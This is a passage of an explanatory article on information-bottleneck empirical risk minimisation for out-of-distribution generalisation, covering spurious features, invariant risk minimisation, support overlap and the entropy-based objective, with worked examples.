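# Information-bottleneck empirical risk minimisation for out-of-distribution generalisation

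## What problem is the method meant to solve?

Information-bottleneck empirical risk minimisation (IB-ERM) is a method for training a classifier to work on data systematically different from its training data. This problem is called out-of-distribution generalisation. It arises when training and test examples come from different distributions, whereas ordinary learning theory assumes they come from the same one. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) introduced IB-ERM in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and proved that it succeeds under certain conditions. Among the predictors whose average training error is below a set limit, the method selects one whose output has the lowest entropy (a measure of how spread out the output's values are).

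### Cows on beaches

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pasture, and most of the camels stand in desert. The network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", without using the animal's shape. It then misclassifies a clear picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

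Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) did not train this network, although later papers, including the one that introduced IB-ERM, often cite it as a real experiment from their *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They did show cow photographs to a commercial image tagger, which returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for an alpine pasture and left "cow" out of its top five labels for two beach scenes. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A network trained at ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of animal pictures from those locations and 41% from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, cut the errors to 8% and 20%. The error at new locations was still more than double, so scenery is probably not the whole explanation, and differences in lighting and camera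 type remain after cropping.

Recent models still have this weakness. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which accompanies an open model for British mammals, warns that such models learn the cameras as much as the animals, and that their accuracy routinely falls at new sites. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, drops markedly on animals in unusual settings, such as polar bears on grass. But a drop in accuracy does not by itself identify the cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that most of the failures are confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also rejects backgrounds as the sole explanation of the drop. This uncertainty about the cause is one reason the theory uses constructed data, where the experimenter knows which features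 are misleading.

### Environments and worst-case risk

An environment is one data distribution among several that share a labelling rule. Pictures from one country might form an environment, or scans from one hospital. Environment $e$ supplies pairs $(X^e, Y^e)$ of input and label. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

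For classification the loss $\ell$ is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is simply the error rate. Let $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ be the training environments and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ the larger set that the predictor may meet. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default method in machine learning, chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training environments. Out-of-distribution generalisation has a different target, the lowest worst-case risk:

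$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

$\mathcal{E}_{all}$ has to be restricted in some way. Otherwise, for any binary classifier $f$, it could include an environment where every label is the opposite of $f$'s prediction, and $f$'s error there would be 100%. A theory therefore needs assumptions about what can change between environments and what stays the same.

For classification, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues use a linear model with latent features, meaning quantities that the learner never observes directly:

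$$Y^e = I(w^* \cdot Z^e_{inv}) \oplus N^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu}).$$

Here $Z_{inv}$ holds the invariant features (the shape of the animal, say) and $Z_{spu}$ the spurious ones (the landscape). The function $I$ returns 1 when its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the vector $w^*$ defines a flat boundary between the two classes. The symbol $\oplus$ is exclusive or, so the label flips when the noise $N^e$ equals 1. This happens with probability $q$, the label noise rate, which is below one half. The invertible matrix $S$ mixes the latent features into the input $X$, because a single pixel doesn't correspond to shape or landscape alone.

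The distributions of $Z_{inv}$ and $Z_{spu}$ may change between environments, and so may the dependence between the two sets of features. For example, camels may become rarer and cows may appear on beaches. The boundary $w^*$, the mixing matrix $S$ and the noise rate $q$ stay the same, and the noise remains independent of both sets of features.

Under these rules the ideal classifier is easy to describe. It undoes $S$, discards $Z_{spu}$ and applies $I(w^* \cdot Z_{inv})$. It errs exactly when the noise flips a label, so its risk is $q$ in every environment, and since $q$ is below one half no classifier can do better. Suppose some rival classifier disagrees with it at a single input. In an environment consisting only of that input, the rival's error is $1-q$. If all such environments are possible, then the worst-case problem has exactly one solution. (The guarantees for IB-ERM rule some of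 them out through support overlap, the condition that feature values met at test already occur somewhere in training.)

A linear classifier scores an input $X$ by a weighted sum that can always be written as $a \cdot Z_{inv} + b \cdot Z_{spu}$, where $Z_{inv}$ and $Z_{spu}$ are the invariant and spurious latent features. The classifier relies on spurious features whenever $b$ is not zero. The learner has only $X$ and the labels, so it cannot compute $b$ directly.

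### Invariant risk minimisation

Before IB-ERM, the leading proposal was to exploit the differences between training environments. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs. That difference is a clue that the link is unreliable, and it is lost if the pictures are pooled and shuffled.

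An earlier method, invariant causal prediction (2016), searched for a subset of the observed variables whose relation to the target stayed stable. That suits a table of named measurements better than an image. Arjovsky and colleagues instead proposed to learn a representation $\Phi$, a transformation of the input, together with a classifier $w$ that acts on it. Their invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is ERM restricted to representations for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

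$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \bar{R}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ in every training environment } e,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the risk averaged over the training environments and $v$ ranges over all the classifiers that could replace $w$.

Solving this exactly is hard, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that number. A large gradient in an environment means that another classifier would do better there.

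"Invariant Risk Minimization" illustrates the constraint with a small regression example. Let $X_1$ be normal with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect. One training environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other has $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression on both variables gives the coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$, which are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. ERM relies mostly on $X_2$ because this lowers the training error, but the resulting predictor makes very large errors in an environment that sets $X_2$ to a million. IRM excludes the representation that keeps both variables, because no single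 pair of coefficients is best in both training environments.

IRM has a general guarantee for linear regression. The model resembles the one for classification, except that $Y^e = w^* \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \epsilon^e$, where the noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2_{sup}$, and is independent of $Z_{inv}$ but may correlate with $Z_{spu}$. If the input has $d$ dimensions and there are more than $2d$ training environments in linear general position, then every IRM solution with a non-zero representation has a worst-case risk of at most $\sigma^2_{sup}$, which is the best achievable.

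General position is a demand for variety. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e],$$

one for each environment, must span more than $d - r$ dimensions, where $r$ is the rank of $\Phi$. Two random halves of one dataset fail this test, since they follow the same distribution. Among genuinely different environments, failure is exceptional. Notably, the guarantee places no limit on how far the test features may lie from the training features.

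Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called the required number of environments pessimistic. Their 2019 synthetic experiments had 20 input dimensions, for which the bound requires more than 40 environments. With only three environments, IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM in every variant they tried, usually by orders of magnitude.

IRM is less reliable for classification. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a linear model with normally distributed features and found that IRM recovers the ideal predictor if the training environments outnumber the spurious dimensions, and otherwise relies on non-invariant features. For non-linear mixing, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective but behaves like ERM's on almost all test points once the test environment is different enough. Many methods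 for graph data still build on IRM, and *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) identifies their need for data already divided into well-defined environments as a barrier to practical use.

### When does the rest of the input add information?

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues trace much of IRM's uneven record to a property of the data. They call invariant features fully informative if, in every environment, the label is independent of the input given those features:

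$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid Z^e_{inv} \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

Invariant features are partially informative if this independence fails in at least one environment. When the features are fully informative, a label in the classification model above can still flip at random, but nothing else in the input helps to predict the flip. If the noise can depend on $Z_{spu}$ in some environments, the invariant features are only partially informative. The ideal worst-case classifier is still $I(w^* \cdot Z_{inv})$, provided that the possible environments include one where the noise is independent of everything else.

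Two versions of a coloured-digit task illustrate the difference. Both add colour to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The colour predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time.

In the original version by Arjovsky and colleagues, now known as AC-CMNIST (the letters AC stand for "anti-causal"), digits from 0 to 4 receive a preliminary label of 0 and digits from 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1. A random quarter of these labels then flip. The colour copies the final, noisy label, except for random errors at a rate of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test. Colour therefore contains information about the flips. Take a 7 in the training environment with 10% errors. From the digit alone, the label is 1 with probability 0.75. If the colour also points to 1, the probability is

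$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1} \approx 0.96,$$

and if the colour points to 0, it is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 0.25.$$

The same digit gives very different odds depending on its colour, so the invariant features are partially informative.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, built the alternative, CS-CMNIST (for "covariate shift"), in which the labels do not flip. The experimenters draw a colour at random and keep the coloured digit with a probability that depends on whether colour and label match. This probability is 0.9 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch in one training environment, 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, and 0.1 and 0.9 at test. Colour and label correlate strongly among the pictures that remain. But a 7 has the label 1 whether it is red or green, so the invariant features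 are fully informative, meaning that colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known. The later IB-ERM experiments use a ten-class variant in which each digit has its own associated colour.

IRM became known for its results on AC-CMNIST. In 2019 its test accuracy was 66.9%, against 17.1% for ERM and a maximum of 75% for any model that uses only the digit, although that success depended on tuning with data from the test environment. On CS-CMNIST, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues found that neither method was clearly better. The definition of full informativeness explains why. If $Z_{inv}$ is fully informative, the probability of a label given the whole input equals its probability given $Z_{inv}$, which is the same in every environment. A representation that keeps the entire input, including colour, therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, so the constraint no longer separates digit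 from colour. IB-ERM is meant to solve this problem.

### Where do human labels belong?

The gap matters because it seems to include most human-labelled image datasets. An annotator names the animal in an image without regard to the pasture behind it. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that such datasets often use several annotators per image to make the labels nearly deterministic. They concluded that ERM should work well in this setting, except when data are scarce, models are limited or the environments' inputs do not overlap. But in the linear classification model of Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, ERM can fail even with unlimited data if the spurious features take new values at test time.

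Classifying a dataset still requires a judgement about how its labels were produced. If the object in a picture is blurred, an annotator may rely on the background, which then adds information about the label. Some labels do not come from the image at all, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray.

Camera-trap images are a borderline case between fully and partially informative features. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues count them as fully informative, explicitly assuming that the annotators did not need the background. Yet Beery and colleagues report that biologists who cannot identify an animal in one frame often consult an easier frame from the same sequence and follow the animal's movement. When the animal is in the dark or half-hidden, the label then depends on information that is not in the frame. The scenery at one camera hardly changes, but the light and vegetation do, and either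 could give a clue to the species when the animal is barely visible. Such frames fit the definition of partially informative features, even if the clear ones do not.

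## Why does low training error not settle which classifier is right?

A training set covers only some of the inputs that a classifier may later be given. Classifiers that make the same predictions on the training inputs have the same training error, however much they disagree on other inputs, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right. This can happen even when the invariant features are fully informative and the labels contain no noise.

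### Two features, four points

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example based on *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020). The invariant feature $X_{inv}$ equals −1 or 1 with equal probability and determines the label. The spurious feature $X_{spu}$ agrees with it with probability $p^e$, which varies between environments but is above one half in training:

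$$Y = \operatorname{sign}(X_{inv}), \qquad X_{spu} = \begin{cases} X_{inv} & \text{with probability } p^e, \\ -X_{inv} & \text{with probability } 1 - p^e. \end{cases}$$

Let the shape feature be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background feature be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The data contain many pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and a few of cows on sand and camels on grass.

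A linear classifier predicts $\operatorname{sign}(w_{inv} X_{inv} + w_{spu} X_{spu})$. Its margin for the correct label is $w_{inv} + w_{spu}$ when the two features agree and $w_{inv} - w_{spu}$ when they disagree. Both are positive exactly when $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$, so every classifier that meets this condition has zero training error. One such classifier uses $X_{inv}$ alone, and another uses $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$.

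Suppose that $X_{spu}$ can take the values −3 and 3 at test, because some landscapes are much sandier or greener than any in the training pictures. The second classifier gives a cow with $X_{spu} = -3$ the score $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and labels it a camel. It gives a camel with $X_{spu} = 3$ the score $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ and labels it a cow. If every animal in an environment stands in the wrong landscape, and the landscapes are all this extreme, the second classifier is wrong every time. The classifier that uses $X_{inv}$ alone is still always right.

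More generally, a classifier with a nonzero spurious weight errs when $X_{spu}$ points the wrong way and $|X_{spu}|$ exceeds $w_{inv}/|w_{spu}|$. This limit is 2 for the classifier above and would be 100 with a spurious weight of 0.01, so a smaller weight raises the limit but does not remove it.

More training environments do not help identify the right classifier, because each one is a mixture of the same four points. A classifier that labels all four correctly has zero error in every mixture, so the set of zero-error classifiers is the same after two environments as after a thousand. IRM's constraint does not shrink this set either, because each classifier in it is already optimal in every environment.

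### Why a small spurious weight costs nothing in training

The same thing happens throughout the linear classification model if a margin separates the invariant features and the spurious features are bounded. The margin condition requires every training value of $Z_{inv}$ to lie at least some distance $c > 0$ from the true boundary $w^* \cdot Z_{inv} = 0$, where $w^*$ has length 1. The bound requires every training value of $Z_{spu}$ to have length at most some number $B$.

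Add a spurious weight vector $\gamma$ to the ideal classifier, with length at most $c/(2B)$. The score changes from $w^* \cdot Z_{inv}$ to $w^* \cdot Z_{inv} + \gamma \cdot Z_{spu}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the change is at most

$$|\gamma \cdot Z_{spu}| \le \|\gamma\| \, \|Z_{spu}\| \le \frac{c}{2B} \cdot B = \frac{c}{2}.$$

The old score was at least $c$ away from zero, so the new one has the same sign and is still at least $c/2$ away. No training prediction changes, so the new classifier's error stays at its minimum, the label noise rate $q$, in every training environment.

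This argument holds even if $Z_{spu}$ is uncorrelated with the label. A feature that was irrelevant in training can receive a small weight without raising the training error, then cause errors once its values grow. Nagarajan and colleagues observed something similar in a deep network. They added a line to one colour channel of every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, regardless of the class, and made the line brighter at test time, as a camera fault might. The network's accuracy dropped by at least 27%.

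The margin, however, is essential. Suppose $X_{inv}$ were spread evenly between −1 and 1, while $X_{spu}$ stayed at −1 or 1 and matched the label 90% of the time. The classifier $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ would then be wrong whenever $X_{inv}$ lay within 0.5 of zero and $X_{spu}$ had the wrong sign, which happens on 5% of the training data. Any other non-zero spurious weight would also cause some training errors, so ERM would set the spurious weight to zero. In this respect, a task with borderline cases is safer for ERM than one where the classes are well separated.

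### Support overlap

The support of a feature is the set of values where its probability (or density, for a continuous feature) is positive. The invariant features satisfy support overlap if every value in their support at test also belongs to their support in at least one training environment, and the same definition applies to spurious features. The distribution can still change under overlap, as *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) points out for causal features. For example, a breed of cow that is rare in training may be the most common one at test.

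Joint support overlap is a stronger condition, which requires every *combination* of invariant and spurious values at test to have occurred in training. If all the training cows stood on grass and all the camels on sand, shape and landscape would each satisfy overlap separately, but a cow on sand would be a new combination. A classifier that used only the landscape would make no training errors but would get that cow wrong.

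Ahuja and colleagues use these conditions to determine when ERM and IRM succeed. They assume the linear classification model, bounded features, a margin between the classes, and support overlap for the invariant features. Under these assumptions, whether either method succeeds depends on the spurious features.

If joint overlap holds, both ERM and IRM solve the worst-case problem. The ideal classifier has error $q$ in every environment, which is the minimum possible in each, and it satisfies IRM's constraint. Any solution of ERM or IRM must therefore also average $q$ over the training environments, which requires error exactly $q$ in each. Such a solution can disagree with the ideal classifier on the training support only on a set of probability zero. Every test input lies in that support, so the two also agree at test. This holds even for solutions that use spurious features. In the two-feature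 example, all four combinations of feature values occur in training. As long as the test values stay at −1 and 1, $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ is always right, even if every test cow is in the desert and every test camel is in the pasture.

Both methods fail if the spurious features can leave their training range. Their solutions still include the ideal classifier with a small spurious weight added, because that classifier is optimal in every training environment. At any invariant value, moving $Z_{spu}$ in the direction that lowers the correct class's score eventually flips the prediction, because the score falls without limit. In an environment concentrated at such a point, the classifier has error $1 - q$.

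In the proof, the spurious values can move arbitrarily far. A limited shift does less harm. If $X_{spu}$ reached only 1.5 in the two-feature example, classifiers with $|w_{spu}|$ below two thirds of $w_{inv}$ would still make no mistakes, but ERM could return a classifier whose spurious weight exceeds that limit.

### Which perfect classifier does training choose?

In this result, "fail" means only that the set of optimal solutions includes bad classifiers, so optimality alone does not guarantee a good one. The set also includes the ideal classifier, and a particular training run may find it. This depends on the training algorithm, which in practice is more likely to reach some solutions than others with equal error.

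One well-known preference is for the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the training points as far as possible from its boundary. Equivalently, it has the shortest weight vector for which every score favours the correct label by at least 1. In the two-feature example this means minimising $w_{inv}^2 + w_{spu}^2$ subject to $w_{inv} - |w_{spu}| \ge 1$. The solution is $w_{inv} = 1$ and $w_{spu} = 0$, which is the ideal classifier. (Gradient descent approaches it too, but very slowly.)

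This success depends on the symmetry of the four points. Suppose that animals in the unusual landscape have more distinctive shapes, so that $X_{inv}$ is −2 or 2 when the features disagree and −1 or 1 when they agree. The conditions become

$$w_{inv} + w_{spu} \ge 1, \qquad 2w_{inv} - w_{spu} \ge 1,$$

and the shortest solution is $w_{inv} = 2/3$, $w_{spu} = 1/3$. This is the classifier $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ again, up to scale. Mixing the features can have the same effect. If the learner sees $X_{inv}$ and $2X_{inv} + X_{spu}$ instead of the original pair, the maximum-margin classifier gives the two inputs equal weight, which amounts to $1.5\,X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$. Ahuja and colleagues likewise warn that the maximum-margin solution has no guarantee once labels are noisy and features mixed.

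Nagarajan and colleagues found that real images produce a similar asymmetry without any special design. They split MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, converted the pictures into a large number of random features, and added one spurious feature with two possible values. Separating more digits required a longer weight vector, presumably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. The minority, whose spurious feature points the wrong way, is small and therefore needs only a short vector. The cheapest solution is to classify the majority largely through the spurious feature and to use the invariant features to correct the exceptions. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the invariant weight vector that the minority needs, divided by the length that the whole training set needs. For a spurious feature with values −1 and 1, they proved that

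$$w_{spu} \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa}.$$

As the spurious correlation in training grew stronger, the minority shrank, and accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell steadily.

The result of that experiment does not contradict the guarantee under joint overlap, even though the spurious feature never left its training range, because the guarantee concerns whole distributions. A finite sample with few exceptions omits most combinations of digit and spurious value, even though each has positive probability. Overlap in the distribution is therefore less reassuring when some combinations are rare.

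*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes another reason why ordinary training favours spurious features. Once a network has used them to fit the majority of the training examples, the loss on those examples flattens out, leaving little gradient for learning the invariant features.

### When the invariant features change too

So far, the invariant features have taken only values that occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that if they can take new values, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, however much data it has.

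Suppose both coordinates of the same four training points are invariant features, $A$ and $B$, and the true label is the sign of either $A + 0.5B$ or $A - 0.5B$. When $A$ and $B$ are each −1 or 1, both rules give the sign of $A$, so the training data are identical under either rule. At $A = 1$, $B = 3$, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives −1. The arithmetic is the same as for the cow in extreme desert, but in that example the model fixed the correct weight of the second feature at zero, whereas here the weight could be 0.5 or −0.5 and the training data do not determine which.

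The general proof has three steps:

1. Start from the true boundary $w^*$ and tilt it slightly, by adding a vector $\gamma$ that is not parallel to it. If the invariant features have length at most $R$ in training and $\gamma$ has length at most $c/(2R)$, the earlier inequality applies with $Z_{inv}$ in place of $Z_{spu}$, and no training label changes. Smaller tilts work as well, so infinitely many boundaries could have produced exactly the same data.
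2. Any two of these boundaries, $w^*$ and $w'$, disagree somewhere. There is always a point $z$ with $w^* \cdot z = 1$ and $w' \cdot z = -1$.
3. A deterministic algorithm returns a single classifier for a given dataset, and that classifier matches at most one of the boundaries. If the truth is any of the others, there is an environment where the classifier's error is $1 - q$.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of finding the right classifier, though an algorithm may still find it by luck. Choosing at random would not restore the guarantee, because there are uncountably many candidate boundaries and a random procedure can give positive probability to at most countably many of them.

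The construction needs at least two invariant dimensions, because a boundary through the origin cannot tilt in one dimension. If the learner also has to find a threshold, however, even one dimension leaves ambiguity. With training values of −1 and 1, any threshold between them fits the data, so the data do not determine the correct label for a test value of 0.3.

Some later work states the result too broadly. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), for example, presents support overlap as necessary for any generalisation in linear classification, but the proof also relies on the margin. If the training features filled a whole ball around the origin, in every combination, any tilt of the boundary would cause some training errors. The data would then determine the boundary everywhere, including outside the ball. The paper still sensibly advises developers to report when a test input has unusual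 invariant features, so that users know the model is extrapolating.

### Why linear regression needs no overlap

The regression guarantee for IRM does not require overlap. Ahuja and colleagues show that the training environments can be diverse enough for the guarantee to hold even if all their features lie in a bounded region. If the invariant features are fully informative, even ERM succeeds.

A regression label is $w^* \cdot Z_{inv}$ plus noise, so it carries information about the size of the score, while a class label gives only the sign. Suppose $Y = X_{inv}$ in the two-feature example is a number to predict. The predictor $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ is then off by 0.5 at every training point, with a squared error of 0.25, so least squares gives the weights 1 and 0 instead. In classification, reducing the score to its sign removes this evidence against the spurious weight.

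Regression keeps this advantage only when the true function is known to be linear. Two linear functions that agree throughout a small region agree everywhere, which is not true of curves. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) compared the sine function with a polynomial that stays within 1.1% of it between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ but diverges further out. A neural network trained on the sine in that range had an error of 0.3% there and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When the same network received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, its error was 0.3% in both ranges, so the training error did not indicate which version would extrapolate.

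They also bounded what any statistical test could achieve. Suppose that two candidate functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on the training range (as a root mean square), and that a test uses $n$ observations with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For at least one of the two candidates, the probability of identifying it correctly is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

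where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the candidates agree exactly in training, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and the bound is one half, the same as a coin toss, for any number of observations. The tilted boundaries are the counterpart of this case in classification.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming linearity or any probability distribution. In their model, the learner is given the correct label for every input in a finite region and must recover the function on an infinite set of inputs. They prove that however small the set of candidate functions, and however large the region, some division into seen and unseen inputs makes the learner fail for some candidate. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about which inputs are seen, such as support overlap.

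Such an assumption can still leave room for extrapolation. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) argues that prediction outside the training support is feasible when the shift affects only features that do not determine the label, and the learner can identify the features that do. In the linear classification model, this corresponds to the case where the invariant features satisfy support overlap and the spurious ones do not. The learner does not have to recover $w^*$ exactly, because any classifier that ignores $Z_{spu}$ and matches the ideal predictions in training will also match them at test. ERM and IRM fall short only because they do not favour such a classifier over one with a small spurious weight. Entropy may provide a reason to prefer it, because in the two-feature example $X_{inv}$ takes two values, while $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ takes four.

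## What does the method minimise, and why might low entropy help?

IB-ERM uses entropy to choose among classifiers with the same training error. The idea comes from data compression research on how few bits can describe a signal and which of its details are worth keeping.

### Entropy and mutual information

The Shannon entropy of a discrete random variable $T$ is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t P(T=t)\,\log_2 P(T=t).$$

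Entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine $T$. A constant has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. Only the probabilities matter, so a variable that equals −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same entropy as one that equals −100 or 100 with equal probability.

The conditional entropy $H(T \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $T$ that remains after someone learns $X$. Mutual information is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty:

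$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X).$$

In the two-feature example, shape $X_{inv}$ and landscape $X_{spu}$ agree 90% of the time, and the label has 1 bit of entropy. Shape determines the label, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information. Landscape leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so their mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

A continuous variable with density $f$ has a differential entropy instead:

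$$h(T) = -\int f(t)\,\log_2 f(t)\,dt.$$

Differential entropy depends on the variable's scale. A variable spread evenly over an interval of length $a$ has a differential entropy of $\log_2 a$, which is 0 for length 1, −1 for length one half, and decreases without limit as the interval shrinks towards zero.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to summarise a signal when only part of it is relevant. A transcript of speech, for example, has far lower entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the words. The existing theory of lossy compression required a measure of how bad each distortion of the signal is, and for speech nobody knows the right one. They let a second variable $Y$, such as the transcript, determine what is relevant. The summary $T$ of a signal $X$ should contain little information about $X$ but much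 about $Y$, so they minimised

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

over all ways of turning $X$ into $T$, including random ones. The number $\beta$ sets the value of relevant information. At $\beta = 0$ the best summary is a single point, and larger values preserve more detail.

This principle assumes one fixed distribution of $X$ and $Y$, so it does not address changing environments. Researchers use it for other purposes. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that classify images through human-readable concepts, to keep irrelevant image details out of the concepts.

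Most classifiers compute their representation $\Phi(X)$ without randomness. For a given input $x$, the representation then has the value $\Phi(x)$ with probability 1, and $-1 \cdot \log_2 1 = 0$. So $H(\Phi(X) \mid X) = 0$, and for discrete data

$$I(X;\Phi(X)) = H(\Phi(X)) - H(\Phi(X) \mid X) = H(\Phi(X)).$$

Removing information about the input is therefore the same as lowering the entropy of the representation. This does not hold when the representation is random. For example, a fair coin toss independent of $X$ has 1 bit of entropy but contains no information about $X$. Tishby and colleagues allowed random representations and wrote that the entropy of the representation "normally is not what we want to minimize".

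Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, minimised the entropy $H(T)$ in place of $I(X;T)$, arguing that mutual information measures the communication needed to send a summary, whereas entropy measures the space needed to store it. The two objectives differ by $H(T \mid X)$, the randomness of the summary, which the original bottleneck rewards. With that reward removed, the solution they derived assigns each input to exactly one value of $T$. It favours values that already have many inputs, which keeps the number of values small.

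Two years before IB-ERM, Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019), in *Entropy Penalty*, had applied the same idea to data from outside the training distribution. For a deterministic network $f$, they started from

$$H(Y \mid f(X)) + \beta\, H(f(X)),$$

where the first term corresponds to the usual training loss. They then rewrote the second term so that the penalty fell on the spread of the network's values within each class. A network trained this way on coloured digits also did well on uncoloured digits and on photographs of house numbers, while most of the methods they compared it with came close to guessing.

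Their theory, however, treats unreliable features as those that correlate weakly with the label or vary a lot, and spurious features need not be like that. In the two-feature example, landscape could match the label 99% of the time in training and still mislead the model at test time. *Conditional entropy minimization principle* (2022) later introduced a method that also minimises an entropy to filter out spurious features, and proves that this recovers the true invariant features under certain assumptions.

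### The objective

IB-ERM minimises the entropy of a classifier's output, summed over the training environments, subject to a limit on its average risk:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} h^e(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{R}(f) \le r_{th}, \qquad \text{with } f = w \cdot \Phi.$$

Here $\Phi$ is a linear representation of the input, $w$ is a linear classifier applied to it, and $f$ is the resulting score. The entropy of the score in environment $e$ is $h^e(f)$, which Shannon entropy replaces for discrete data. The classifier's risk averaged over the training environments is $\bar{R}(f)$, and the risk threshold $r_{th}$ is the highest value allowed for this average. Adding IRM's constraint gives the companion method IB-IRM.

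The threshold determines which classifiers are accurate enough, and entropy ranks those that remain. Being more accurate than the threshold requires does not improve a classifier's rank.

Ahuja and colleagues use the two-feature example to show why this might work. When shape and landscape agree 90% of the time, the four combinations have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. A classifier that uses both features, such as $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$, gives each combination its own score. The entropy of the score is then

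$$-2(0.45 \log_2 0.45) - 2(0.05 \log_2 0.05) \approx 1.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The table compares it with the alternatives.

| What the classifier uses | Entropy of the score | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature (a constant) | 0 bits | 50% |
| Landscape only | 1 bit | 10% |
| Shape only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Both, as in $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ | 1.47 bits | 0% |

With $r_{th} = 0$, only the last two rows are allowed, and minimising entropy selects the one that uses shape alone. Using the landscape as well splits the cows' score of 1 into 1.5 on grass and 0.5 on sand. The split adds 0.47 bits of entropy but does not help to predict the label, because shape already determines it.

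A tiny spurious weight, which ERM has no reason to remove, costs just as much. The classifier $X_{inv} + 0.01\,X_{spu}$ also has four different scores, so its entropy is again 1.47 bits. (With continuous features the cost does shrink as the weight shrinks.)

Entropy only measures variety in the training data. If every training picture showed grass, $X_{spu}$ would always be 1, and $X_{inv} + 0.5\,X_{spu}$ would have the same entropy as $X_{inv}$. IB-ERM would then not favour either, although only $X_{inv}$ is reliable in desert pictures. The argument therefore requires the spurious feature to vary in training, and to add variety to the score rather than cancel some of it. The theorem for IB-ERM ensures both through an assumption about how the spurious features arise.

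### The entropy of what?

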